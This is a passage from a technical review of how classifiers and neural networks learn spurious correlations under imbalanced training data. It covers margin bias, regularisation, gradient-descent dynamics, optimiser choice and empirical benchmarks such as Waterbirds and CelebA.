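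The exponential loss shows how the factor loses its influence during training. Once a linear classifier separates the data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights. If m is an example's margin before scaling and t is the scale, a factor a turns the example's loss into

a × e^(−tm) = e^(−t(m − ln(a)/t)).

The factor therefore acts like reducing the example's margin by ln(a)/t. For a = 19 this is about 2.94/t, which approaches zero as t grows. Sagawa and colleagues note that the reweighted and ordinary solutions coincide both as the penalty on the weights approaches zero and in the limit of infinitely many gradient descent steps.

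The equivalence fails if the model cannot fit every example. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large weights, which left some training errors, lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. The same penalty did not fix ERM's worst-group error, because ordinary ERM still gives the minority context a weight of only 1 − p. Discarding majority examples changes the conditions that the max-margin solution must satisfy, so it can change the solution.

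### When least squares learns no spurious correlation

The preference for small weights matters only if the data leave a choice. In the data that Bombari and Mondelli analyse in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, the spurious inputs add nothing to what the core inputs reveal about the label. If there are enough examples to determine every weight, unpenalised least squares has a single solution,

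estimated weights = true weights + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀe,

where Z is the table of inputs and e is the label noise. The true weights on the spurious inputs are zero, and the second term averages to zero over the noise. The model therefore learns no spurious correlation on average, although a particular sample may still give those inputs small weights by chance.

A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared norm to the loss, changes this. Suppose that the label equals a core feature of ±1 and that a spurious feature matches it with probability p. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength τ, the reliance ratio is

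k = τ(2p − 1) / (τ + 4p(1 − p)).

Without a penalty, k is zero at every p below one. At τ = 0.1, k is 0.31 when p = 0.95 and 0.70 when p = 0.99, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated inputs than when it is all on one. In this example k never reaches 1, so the penalty reduces the margin in the minority context without changing any prediction. If the spurious feature had a larger scale than the core feature, even a modest weight on it could do more damage.

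Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on spurious features by replacing an input's core part with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. Under their assumptions, which include plenty of data relative to the number of inputs, this reliance is positive and still rises with the penalty at the value that gives the lowest ordinary test loss. Someone who tunes the penalty on data with the training mix will therefore choose a model that relies partly on spurious features.

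The result also extends to models with far more parameters than examples. A network with a fixed random first layer provably makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the network is trained without one. This implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the network's units are, and it is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, so more data weakens it. In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for a common type of unit, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation. With almost linear units, the penalty was about 0.005 and the correlation nearly vanished.

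When there are fewer training examples than input features, a model that uses a spurious feature can fit the data with smaller weights than one that uses only core features, even if the core features determine the label exactly. Khani and Liang, whose work the Stanford AI Lab describes on its blog, give an example with one training point. Its three core features are 1, 0 and 0, its spurious feature is 1, and its target is 2. Fitting the point with the first core feature alone takes a weight of 2, which gives a squared norm of 4. Giving that feature and the spurious one a weight of 1 each fits the point equally well with a squared norm of 2.

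The damage depends on how the spurious feature relates to the core features in new data. In the example, the core features are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model with smaller weights, which uses the spurious feature, predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its coefficient is correct for z₂, which the core-only model would ignore, but has the wrong sign for z₃. Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error depending on the test data, even if the feature and the target are independent in training. Balancing the contexts therefore cannot guarantee a robust model when many feature directions are missing from the training data.

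### What has followed since 2020

Later experiments showed that large models are not a problem in themselves. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of image and language models trained with ordinary ERM. Larger models did no worse on their worst group in any setting. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones did steadily better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

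This is compatible with the earlier findings, since larger models did harm under reweighting. The gain from pretraining also fits the argument about norms. If pretraining has already produced features that separate the birds clearly, fitting all the images by their core features should need smaller weights, so using the shortcut reduces the weights by less. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the role of pretraining to future work.

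*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of memorisation by adding and removing the noise inputs. In its illustration, p is 0.9, the core feature matches the label perfectly, and the spurious feature has a larger scale, so the classifier learns it first. Without noise inputs, the classifier can fit the minority examples only by shifting its weight to the core feature, and it then does well in both contexts. When the noise inputs are present, it memorises the minority examples instead and keeps relying on the spurious feature.

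They also prove a theorem for linear classifiers with a vanishing penalty on the weights. Without noise inputs, accuracy on new examples approaches 100%, which is possible only if the core feature has almost no noise. With noise inputs, the predictions follow the spurious feature on almost every new example, and p only has to exceed 0.501 for this to happen.

A norm calculation suggests that the second result needs a further condition. If the spurious feature outweighs the core feature, the noise inputs must give every minority example a margin of at least 1, which requires a squared norm of about n_min/L or more. A perfect core feature separates all the examples with a squared norm of 1. The max-margin classifier can therefore rely on the spurious feature only while n_min is below about L. The theorem does not state this condition, although it allows the number of examples to grow without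 limit.

Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. For each training image, they estimated how much the network's confidence in the correct label depended on having that image in the training set. The dependence was greater for birds on mismatched backgrounds than for birds on their usual backgrounds. This is direct evidence that ERM memorises more in the minority context, but it does not show that memorisation caused the network to rely on the background.

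Memorisation is not always harmful. In a regression example with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues gave the model very faint noise inputs. The model learned the true curve and used the noise inputs only to fit the errors in the labels. When they made the noise inputs ten times stronger, the model learned only part of the curve and memorised the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses memorisation to choose training data.

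Small weights are also not the only reason that linear models favour the majority. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study clusters of examples whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. Under squared loss, the size of the weight in the direction of a cluster with share s, distance D from the origin and average variance v is

sD / (v + sD²).

With D = 1 and v = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83 and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. With v = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. So the majority's advantage comes from the spread of examples within each cluster, and it disappears when the clusters are very tight, as with the four points.

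Lim and colleagues show that this advantage can persist when an added penalty keeps the margins from growing, and they conclude that the max-margin tendency is not the only major cause of reliance on shortcuts. Their formula describes the best linear fit to the whole distribution, so it holds even with unlimited data and is better grouped with the effects of the training average.

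## What gradient descent learns first and unlearns slowly

On the four points of the previous section, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent stopped after a finite time puts some weight on it, and more when the majority share is higher. The other two causes do not apply. The core feature predicts every label, so minimising the training average does not ultimately require the spurious one, and more data would only add copies of the same four points.

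### The four points over time

With x₁ = y, and x₂ = y or −y depending on the context, the average exponential loss is

p × e^(−(w₁ + w₂)) + (1 − p) × e^(−(w₁ − w₂)).

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Let a = w₁ + w₂ be the margin of the majority points and b = w₁ − w₂ the margin of the minority points. Each margin then grows at a rate that depends only on itself:

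da/dt = 2p × e^(−a)

db/dt = 2(1 − p) × e^(−b).

Starting from zero weights, the solution is

a = ln(1 + 2pt)

b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The core weight w₁ is half the sum of the margins, and the spurious weight w₂ is half their difference. As t grows, w₂ levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), while w₁ keeps growing like ln t. The reliance ratio k = w₂/w₁ therefore falls towards zero, but only about as fast as 1/ln t.

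| Majority share p | k at the start | k at t = 10 | k at t = 1,000 | k at t = 1,000,000 | Limit of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

The starting value is 2p − 1. When the weights are zero, every example has the same loss, so the first step averages the examples. They all push w₁ up, while a share p pushes w₂ up and the rest push it down. Nagarajan and colleagues identify this as the step in which gradient descent learns the spurious correlation.

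Later steps do not reverse it. The push on w₂ at time t is

(2p − 1) / [(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)],

which is positive at every t. The spurious weight never shrinks in this example, and k falls only because the core weight outgrows it. That takes a long time because the exponential loss produces tiny gradients once the classifier gets the examples right. Log loss behaves in much the same way.

### When the leftover weight causes errors

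The classifier gets all four points right at every t above zero, so a change in the mix alone would not reduce its accuracy. The leftover weight reduces accuracy only if deployment also changes the strength of the features. A minority example with core strength u and spurious strength s has margin u × w₁ − s × w₂, which is positive when u/s exceeds k.

At t = 1,000 and p = 0.99, the classifier therefore fails on a minority example whose core signal is less than 43% as strong as its spurious one. At p = 0.999, this threshold rises to 75%. A partly hidden bird can weaken the core signal, and an unusually vivid background can strengthen the spurious one.

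The formula also gives the training time needed to withstand a spurious feature twice as strong as the core one, which requires k to fall below one half. This happens at about t = 7 for p = 0.9, t = 420 for p = 0.99 and t = 15,000 for p = 0.999. With a learning rate of 0.1, t = 15,000 is about 150,000 steps, on a problem with only four distinct points.

### A general bound and a test with duplicated images

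Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to core features with any number of dimensions. Their theorem keeps the conditions of their easy tasks and assumes that the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples, so the max-margin classifier again ignores the spurious feature. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, divided by the core features' contribution, lies between constant multiples of

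ln[ (1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p))) ] / ln t

and

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. Only the upper bound grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the theorem guarantees some reliance on the spurious feature at high p but does not determine how much. The four-point solution behaves like the upper bound once t is large.

This effect is harder to isolate in a neural network, because an imbalanced dataset usually also has too few minority examples. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided the problem by duplicating images. In their control set for the binary digit task, each of 30,000 images appeared twice, once with an added spurious channel that matched the label and once with a channel that opposed it. They then copied the majority versions until they outnumbered the minority versions ten to one, which raised the total to 330,000 images and p to about 0.91.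 Copies add no new conditions for a max-margin classifier to satisfy, so any extra reliance on the spurious channel must come from training.

When the researchers changed the strength of the spurious channel or reversed its relation to the label, a fully connected network trained on the duplicated set was less robust than one trained on the control set. A residual network gave a similar result on ten-class CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured line. Overall accuracy was low in that experiment because the dataset had only 5,000 distinct images, which were copied to make 50,000 in the control set and 455,000 in the duplicated set.

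The experiment is good evidence that the proportions of examples matter even when the distinct examples stay the same, but it does not show that the four-point mechanism explains everything the networks did. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the control set, where the line carried no information about the label, was not fully robust. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

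### A different optimiser, a different path

If reliance on spurious features depends on the path of training, it should also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient to choose the direction. It is a simplified model of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

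On the four points, sign descent raises both weights equally until w₂ reaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), the same limit as before. w₂ then stays there, while w₁ grows in proportion to t instead of ln t. At p = 0.999, 10,000 steps of size 0.001 bring k down to about 0.35. With ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, k is still about 0.75 after the same number of steps.

In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) derive a similar contrast for general losses. They consider an early stage of training in which every step lowers the majority's loss, no matter which small group is the minority. The minority's strength ψ is roughly its share of the data multiplied by how sharply its loss can change. During this stage, the gradient's length is at least a constant times ψ.

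Gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so leaving the stage could take time proportional to 1/ψ². Sign descent does not slow down as the gradient shrinks, so its bound is proportional to 1/ψ. The same holds for spectral descent, which rescales whole weight matrices and is a simplified model of the optimiser Muon. If the minority becomes ten times weaker, the bound grows a hundredfold for gradient descent and tenfold for the other two.

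These are upper bounds, and Lezane and colleagues warn that comparing them does not prove that sign descent leaves the stage earlier on any given problem. Leaving the stage also does not mean that the model has learned the minority.

Their experiments point the same way, however. In a dataset of forest plots, aspen made up 1.6% of the examples and was hidden inside a larger class. A network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, classified 63.9% of the aspen plots correctly, against 51.4% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch. On the majority, the difference was less than 3 points. In an image experiment with a reduced class of cars, AdamW and Muon were ahead over the first 30 iterations, but accuracy on both the minority and the majority passed 99% after iteration 40. There the optimiser affected how soon the networks learned the rare class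 but had little effect on their final accuracy. The minorities in both experiments were rare kinds of example in which no feature reversed its meaning, so the results support the argument about spurious features only indirectly.

### Telling the contexts apart after one epoch

In the four-point example, the two features have equal strength, and the minority points are on the right side from the start. This changes if x₂ is stronger. Let x₂ take the values ±B. The minority margin then begins to grow at the rate

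1 − B²(2p − 1),

which is negative when B²(2p − 1) is greater than one. With B = 2 and p = 0.99, the classifier gets the minority points wrong until roughly t = 45, and with p = 0.999 until nearly t = 500. It classifies them correctly after that, and in the limit it still ignores x₂.

Theory for neural networks leads to the same condition. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network under squared loss, using an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at first. Early in training, each feature's contribution to the output is proportional to the product of training time, the feature's squared length and its correlation with the label. For two equally common classes with the same majority share p, the spurious feature's contribution divided by the core feature's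 is (2p − 1) times the ratio of their squared lengths.

A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses a different approximation, valid for very wide networks. If the spurious feature's strength multiplied by 2p − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength, the expected margin is at first positive for every majority example and negative for every minority one. This requires the spurious feature to be about 11% stronger than the core feature at p = 0.95 and twice as strong at p = 0.75.

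A network's early outputs should therefore indicate which context an example came from. SPARE, a method based on this idea, trains a network for a few epochs (passes through the training data), clusters its outputs within each class, and then restarts training with the small clusters sampled more often. Yang and colleagues clustered the outputs after the second epoch on Waterbirds and after the first on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA. Balancing the groups by their true labels gave 86.3% and 85.0%.

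Such gains would be hard to obtain if the clusters had little to do with the contexts. But Yang and colleagues chose the epoch for these benchmarks using a validation set with group labels, and the networks had already been trained on other images. The researchers also tried the method on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a network trained from scratch and no group labels to guide the choice of epoch. By epoch 8, a link between green leaves and the insect class was visible in the clusters, and the ordinary network kept relying on the leaves until the end of training.

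A second theorem in the same paper bounds the core feature's contribution to the output on majority examples once the nearly linear phase has converged. If the minority is a vanishing share of its class, this contribution is at most about √2 × R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. The cleaner the spurious feature is relative to the core one, the less the core feature can contribute. The cause differs from that of the first theorem. As in the Gaussian model, the best linear fit to the training mix favours the cleaner feature, so this is an effect of the training average.

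### A simple shortcut and a harder rule

In the examples so far, a linear rule on the core feature can solve the task. LaBonte and Muthukumar study a more complicated rule in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In these data, described earlier, the label depends on whether two values differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, function), and a third value matches the label with probability p. The rest of the d values in each input are noise.

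In this experiment, a two-layer network trains with SGD on log loss and sees new examples at every step, so its errors are unlikely to come from memorised exceptions. The XOR rule always gives the correct label, so the average training loss does not favour the shortcut if the network can represent the rule.

Let η be the learning rate. Earlier work had shown that SGD learns XOR in about ln(d)/η steps when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with a strong enough shortcut, after about as many steps, the network's accuracy approaches 100% in the majority context and zero in the minority one as d grows. The proof follows the network through three phases:

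- In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially for about ln(ln d)/η steps. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut gets a steady extra push that is larger by a factor of about √d.
- For most of training, the network already classifies the majority examples with a comfortable margin. Their gradients become small, which slows the shortcut's growth and almost stops the growth of the XOR weights.

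The proof needs the minority share 1 − p to be much smaller than 1/ln d, and so to vanish as d grows. Only the last phase uses this condition. In that phase, the shortcut weights grow in proportion to

p − 1/(1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the typical size of the margin. Growth stops at g = ln(p/(1 − p)), when the network gives probability p to the label that the shortcut indicates. This is the correct probability for a model that knows only the shortcut. If the minority share is constant, the margin reaches this value during training and the shortcut weights stop growing, so the argument for continued suppression of XOR fails.

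The evidence about a constant minority share is weaker. In simulations with d = 100, the shortcut dominated at p = 0.9. With larger minority shares, the shortcut weights rose and then shrank, and some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both contexts correctly. It kept the shortcut after learning XOR, with different neurons carrying the two features.

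LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a single idealised neuron whose shortcut weight has settled. Its XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate 2p(1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)). If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut weight at about t = 13 for p = 0.9, t = 59 for p = 0.99 and t = 400 for p = 0.999. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p) when p is close to one. The formula gives a growth rate of zero at p = 0.5 because the idealised neuron can learn XOR only if it already has some weight on the shortcut, so it is not a useful guide near that value.

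### Experiments in which imbalance helped

All the results above suggest that a larger majority share makes the core rule harder to learn. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) found the opposite in some small transformers. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was the parity of their sum (odd or even). The shortcut was the parity of the largest number in one version of the task and the parity of the first number in a second version.

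They trained each model on 16,384 examples for 15,000 epochs and tested it every 100 epochs on 2,048 examples in which the shortcut was always wrong. They counted a run as successful if the model got every example right in at least one test. The models differed in their number of layers and number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence.

| Shortcut | Model | Successes at p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
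|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | One layer, one head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Largest number | One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Largest number | Two layers, one head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Largest number | Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| First number | One layer, one head | 1 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| First number | Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

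With 30 runs per setting, the rise from 0 to 23 successes is far too large to be chance. The smallest model shows the familiar pattern, in which imbalance keeps it relying on the largest-number shortcut.

Chou and Hoang attribute the rise to what they call shortcut saturation. At p = 0.9, a model soon learns the shortcut and gets nearly all the majority examples right, so their gradients almost vanish. The minority examples keep producing large gradients, so a model with enough capacity can still learn the true rule from them. At p = 0.5, the shortcut carries no information, so the model never reaches this state.

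Attention measurements fit this account. At p = 0.9, the attention heads of the two-layer, two-head models first learned to favour larger numbers, as the shortcut requires. Models that later succeeded ended with an average of 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in those that failed. At p = 0.5, no strong preference for larger numbers appeared. Chou and Hoang say that this evidence is correlational. They did not, for example, force attention away from the largest number to see whether the model would then learn the rule.

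The gradient sizes are weaker support than they first appear. At p = 0.9, the average gradient on minority examples was about 17 times as long as the one on majority examples in the two-layer, two-head models, and 8.8 times as long in the one-layer, one-head models. Chou and Hoang take p/(1 − p), which is 9, as the minimum that the example counts predict. But a model that has stopped learning would show the same ratio. Training stalls when

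p × (majority gradient) + (1 − p) × (minority gradient) = 0,

so the minority gradient must then be p/(1 − p) times as long and point in the opposite direction. The one-layer models match this closely, with ratios of 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8 at the three shares, against predictions of 1, 2.3 and 9. At p = 0.7 and 0.9, their two gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. A large minority gradient therefore does not by itself move the model towards the true rule. Only the excess above 9 in the two-layer models could be a sign of something more, and it varied widely between runs.

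Another explanation is that the shortcut teaches the model part of the true rule. The model must learn which numbers are odd to use the shortcut, and it needs the same knowledge to work out whether the sum is odd. In the two-layer, two-head models, when the heads' preference for large numbers peaked, they already represented odd and even numbers well at p = 0.9 but poorly at p = 0.5. If this explanation is right, imbalance would help only when the shortcut and the rule share a component, and a forest background and a bird's shape do not share one.

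The true rule was also hard to learn from balanced data. At p = 0.5, where the shortcut was useless, the larger models failed because they never found the rule. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs at every majority share, so imbalance could not raise its success rate. The difficulty of the rule may explain why the result differs from the XOR theorem, where SGD readily learns the rule without a shortcut and adding one can only hinder learning.

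Imbalance helped more consistently across tasks than depth did. When the label was the remainder of the sum after division by three, a shortcut based on the first number would match the label a third of the time by chance. The two-layer, two-head model never succeeded when the shortcut matched that often, but it succeeded in 28 of 30 runs when the shortcut matched 15% of the time and in 27 of 30 when it matched half the time. But when the shortcut was based on the largest number, one-layer models did best, succeeding in 15 of 30 runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 8.

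Many successes were also temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the two-layer, two-head model reached a perfect score in 21 of 30 runs at p = 0.9, but in 15 of those it later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. The final model followed the true rule in only 6 of the 30 runs.

This is consistent with the proof that the gap between the contexts' risks never narrows as p rises, because that proof concerns exact minimisers. In these tasks the true rule gets every example right, so with unlimited data and a model that can represent it, that rule has the lowest possible average loss at every p below one. Chou and Hoang measured how often training on a finite sample found the true rule, and the majority share can change the chance of finding it without changing which rule is best.

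## Measurements in trained networks

The transformers in the parity experiments were small and learned an artificial task. Practitioners usually take a network pretrained on a large general dataset and train it further on their own data. When researchers raise the majority share in this setting, minority accuracy usually falls, but the size of the fall differs greatly between tasks.

### Accuracy at several majority shares

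Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer residual network by ERM on three versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Majority share p | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
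|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.3% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.95 | 90.7% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 38.4% | 94.6% |

The means appear to give each context equal weight. If so, accuracy in the minority context was at least 81% at p = 0.95 and at least 43% at p = 1, because accuracy in the majority context cannot exceed 100%. A model that used only the background would have scored zero in the minority context, so the network made some use of the bird even when it had seen no minority examples.

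The share alone does not determine accuracy. At p = 0.95, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network scored almost 14 points lower in its worst group, so differences in training can also have a large effect.

Park and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST and varied p, the share of training examples in which colour predicts the label. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 30.9% at p = 0.8, 7.8% at p = 0.9, 10.1% at p = 0.95 and 8.5% at p = 0.99. Shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so above p = 0.75 the best rule follows colour and gets every minority example wrong. At p = 0.9 and above, the networks came close to following this rule, and the differences between those three accuracies are within the variation between runs. At p = 0.8, colour is only slightly more reliable than shape, so a network that falls a little short of the best rule can still get many minority examples right.

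Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% of that of the majority groups to equal size, which corresponds to p falling from about 0.95 to 0.5.

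Worst-group accuracy generally rose as the groups became more equal in size, but on MultiNLI it dipped when they were nearly equal. Hill and colleagues explain the dip by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups. They kept the total number of examples fixed, so balancing also removed examples from the majority groups, and one of these may have become the worst group. The dip would therefore be evidence against the predicted effect of the mix only if accuracy fell in the minority groups.

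In the replication by Delzer and Bender, worst-group accuracy was close to zero when the correlation was strong, and it dropped most steeply for simple spurious features, such as the opacity of a watermark on a portrait. Many of the models still classified every minority training example correctly, which suggests that they memorised those examples and that limited data was part of the cause.

### When the share hardly matters

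A network whose predictions don't change with the mix of contexts can be evidence against the account only if the contexts require different predictions and the context can't be inferred from the input. The monotonicity result would be wrong if, on such a task, a network trained close to its minimum average loss had a lower minority loss as p rose.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found many cases in which a subgroup's share of the training data had almost no effect on accuracy. They fine-tuned networks on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each pair of subgroups, they raised one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The fitted change in accuracy from 0% to 100% ranged from zero to about 14 points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not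 its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them.

An experiment with coloured digits helps explain the difference. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and colour was unrelated to the answer. Changing the shares of red and green images barely affected accuracy. But accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply when those digits became rare in training, as did accuracy on digits above five when they became rare. A network can apply what it has learned about a red 3 to a green 3, but learning that 3 is odd does not help it classify 8.

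Alloula and colleagues argue that the share matters when the pretrained network represents the two subgroups differently. Let ε be the total variation distance between the subgroups' representations within each class, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. For two classifiers that use the same representation, they prove that

change in subgroup accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

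where both changes are absolute values. If ε is zero and the classes are equally common in both subgroups, the probability of the label given the representation is the same in both. The mix then has no effect on the best prediction, as in the earlier formula for P(y | x).

The bound is too loose to predict much by itself. The measured distance between low and high digits was only 0.17, yet the bound would still allow a change of at least 34 points. The correlation between separation and sensitivity is more informative, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks rather than only the last layer. When they added a penalty that reduced the separation by about 13%, the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to zero. This supports a causal link, although the slope was already small without the penalty.

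None of these subgroups involved a feature known to reverse its meaning. The results therefore show that rarity alone does not make a model fail, but not what happens when the contexts conflict.

Balancing the contexts also helps less if the labels are wrong. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. A larger minority share in the strong model's data increased its gain over the weak model when the weak model had learned from balanced data. If the weak model had learned from imbalanced data, however, the gain shrank as the minority share rose towards one half, probably because the weak model mislabelled many minority examples and adding more of them added more wrong labels.

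### Proportion or number

A rare context usually makes up a small share of the data and has few examples. Its share affects the training average, while the number of examples also affects how much a model has to memorise.

Most experiments change both the share and the number of minority examples at once. Hill and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so their networks saw about ten times as many minority examples at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95. A better way to test the effect of the share is to keep the minority examples and add majority ones. Nagarajan and colleagues did this with copied images, and the networks became less robust.

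*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) uses a training set of face images in which only about 1% conflict with the spurious attribute. The experiment separately varies the share and the number of conflicting images in an auxiliary set that a debiasing method uses to pick out core features.

| Conflicting images in the auxiliary set | Matching images per conflicting image | Accuracy |
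|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 81.4% |
| All | 1 | 77.5% |
| All | 2 | 75.5% |
| All | 10 | 70.9% |
| Half | 0 | 78.1% |
| A tenth | 0 | 75.8% |

Adding matching images lowered accuracy even though the number of conflicting images stayed the same, and removing conflicting images lowered it even when there were no matching images. So both the proportion and the number of conflicting images mattered. However, the final model was not trained by plain ERM, and these effects may differ in size under plain ERM.

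The number of majority examples can also matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) examines a method that trains one network to rely on a spurious feature and uses its mistakes to train a second. The second network improved when the first saw only a fifth of the conflicting examples, but got worse again when the researchers also removed four fifths of the matching examples. They infer that a network needs enough matching examples to learn the spurious feature. This evidence is indirect because they measured the second network's accuracy.

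There is no reliable formula for how a group's share of the training set trades off against its number of examples. *Representation Matters* (2021) fitted a formula that predicts each group's error from the size of the group and the size of the whole training set. The formula followed the general trends, but some of its estimated parameters had large standard errors and changed with the design of the experiment. Alloula and colleagues found similar formulas unstable on their data and used straight lines instead.

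### Where the reliance sits

The last layer of a classification network is usually a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. A network may fail in the minority context because its earlier layers do not represent the core feature, or because its last layer gives that feature too little weight.

The grey-background results support the second explanation for Waterbirds. On grey backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was about 94% at every majority share. The network that had seen no minority images scored 94.6%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A linear classifier also adds the contributions of its features, so the earlier formulas are a reasonable approximation here.

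The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, though, and may already have represented birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues ran another test on images of a digit above a coat or a dress. The clothing determined the label, and the digit was a spurious feature that was easier to learn. Worst-group accuracy was 83% at p = 0.95, 72% at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1. Fitting a new last layer to balanced data, while leaving the earlier layers unchanged, raised these figures to 95%, 94% and 90%. The earlier layers had evidently kept most of the information about the clothing, even at p = 1.

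*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares ERM with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group, before and after refitting the last layers on balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from how it weighted the features, and ERM's features were just as good. On CelebA, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 44% to 89%.

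Refitting helped much less on satellite images, where the task is to identify how land or buildings are used in different regions of the world. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 31% to 42%. These images look unlike those in ImageNet, so the network had to learn more of its features from the training data. The test images also came from later years, so more than the mix of contexts shifted, and the low accuracy cannot be attributed to the earlier layers alone. Izmailov and colleagues found that, in general, the choice of pretraining strongly affected feature quality.

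Some researchers reported that refitting the last layer helped even on data with the same imbalance as the training set. Hill and colleagues later found no such benefit on any of their four datasets when they left the classes unbalanced. Refitting helped when the new data were more balanced than the training data and hurt when they were less balanced. A last layer fitted at a given ratio of minority to majority examples scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. The last layer's weights thus depend on the mix of data used to fit them, as the linear model predicts.

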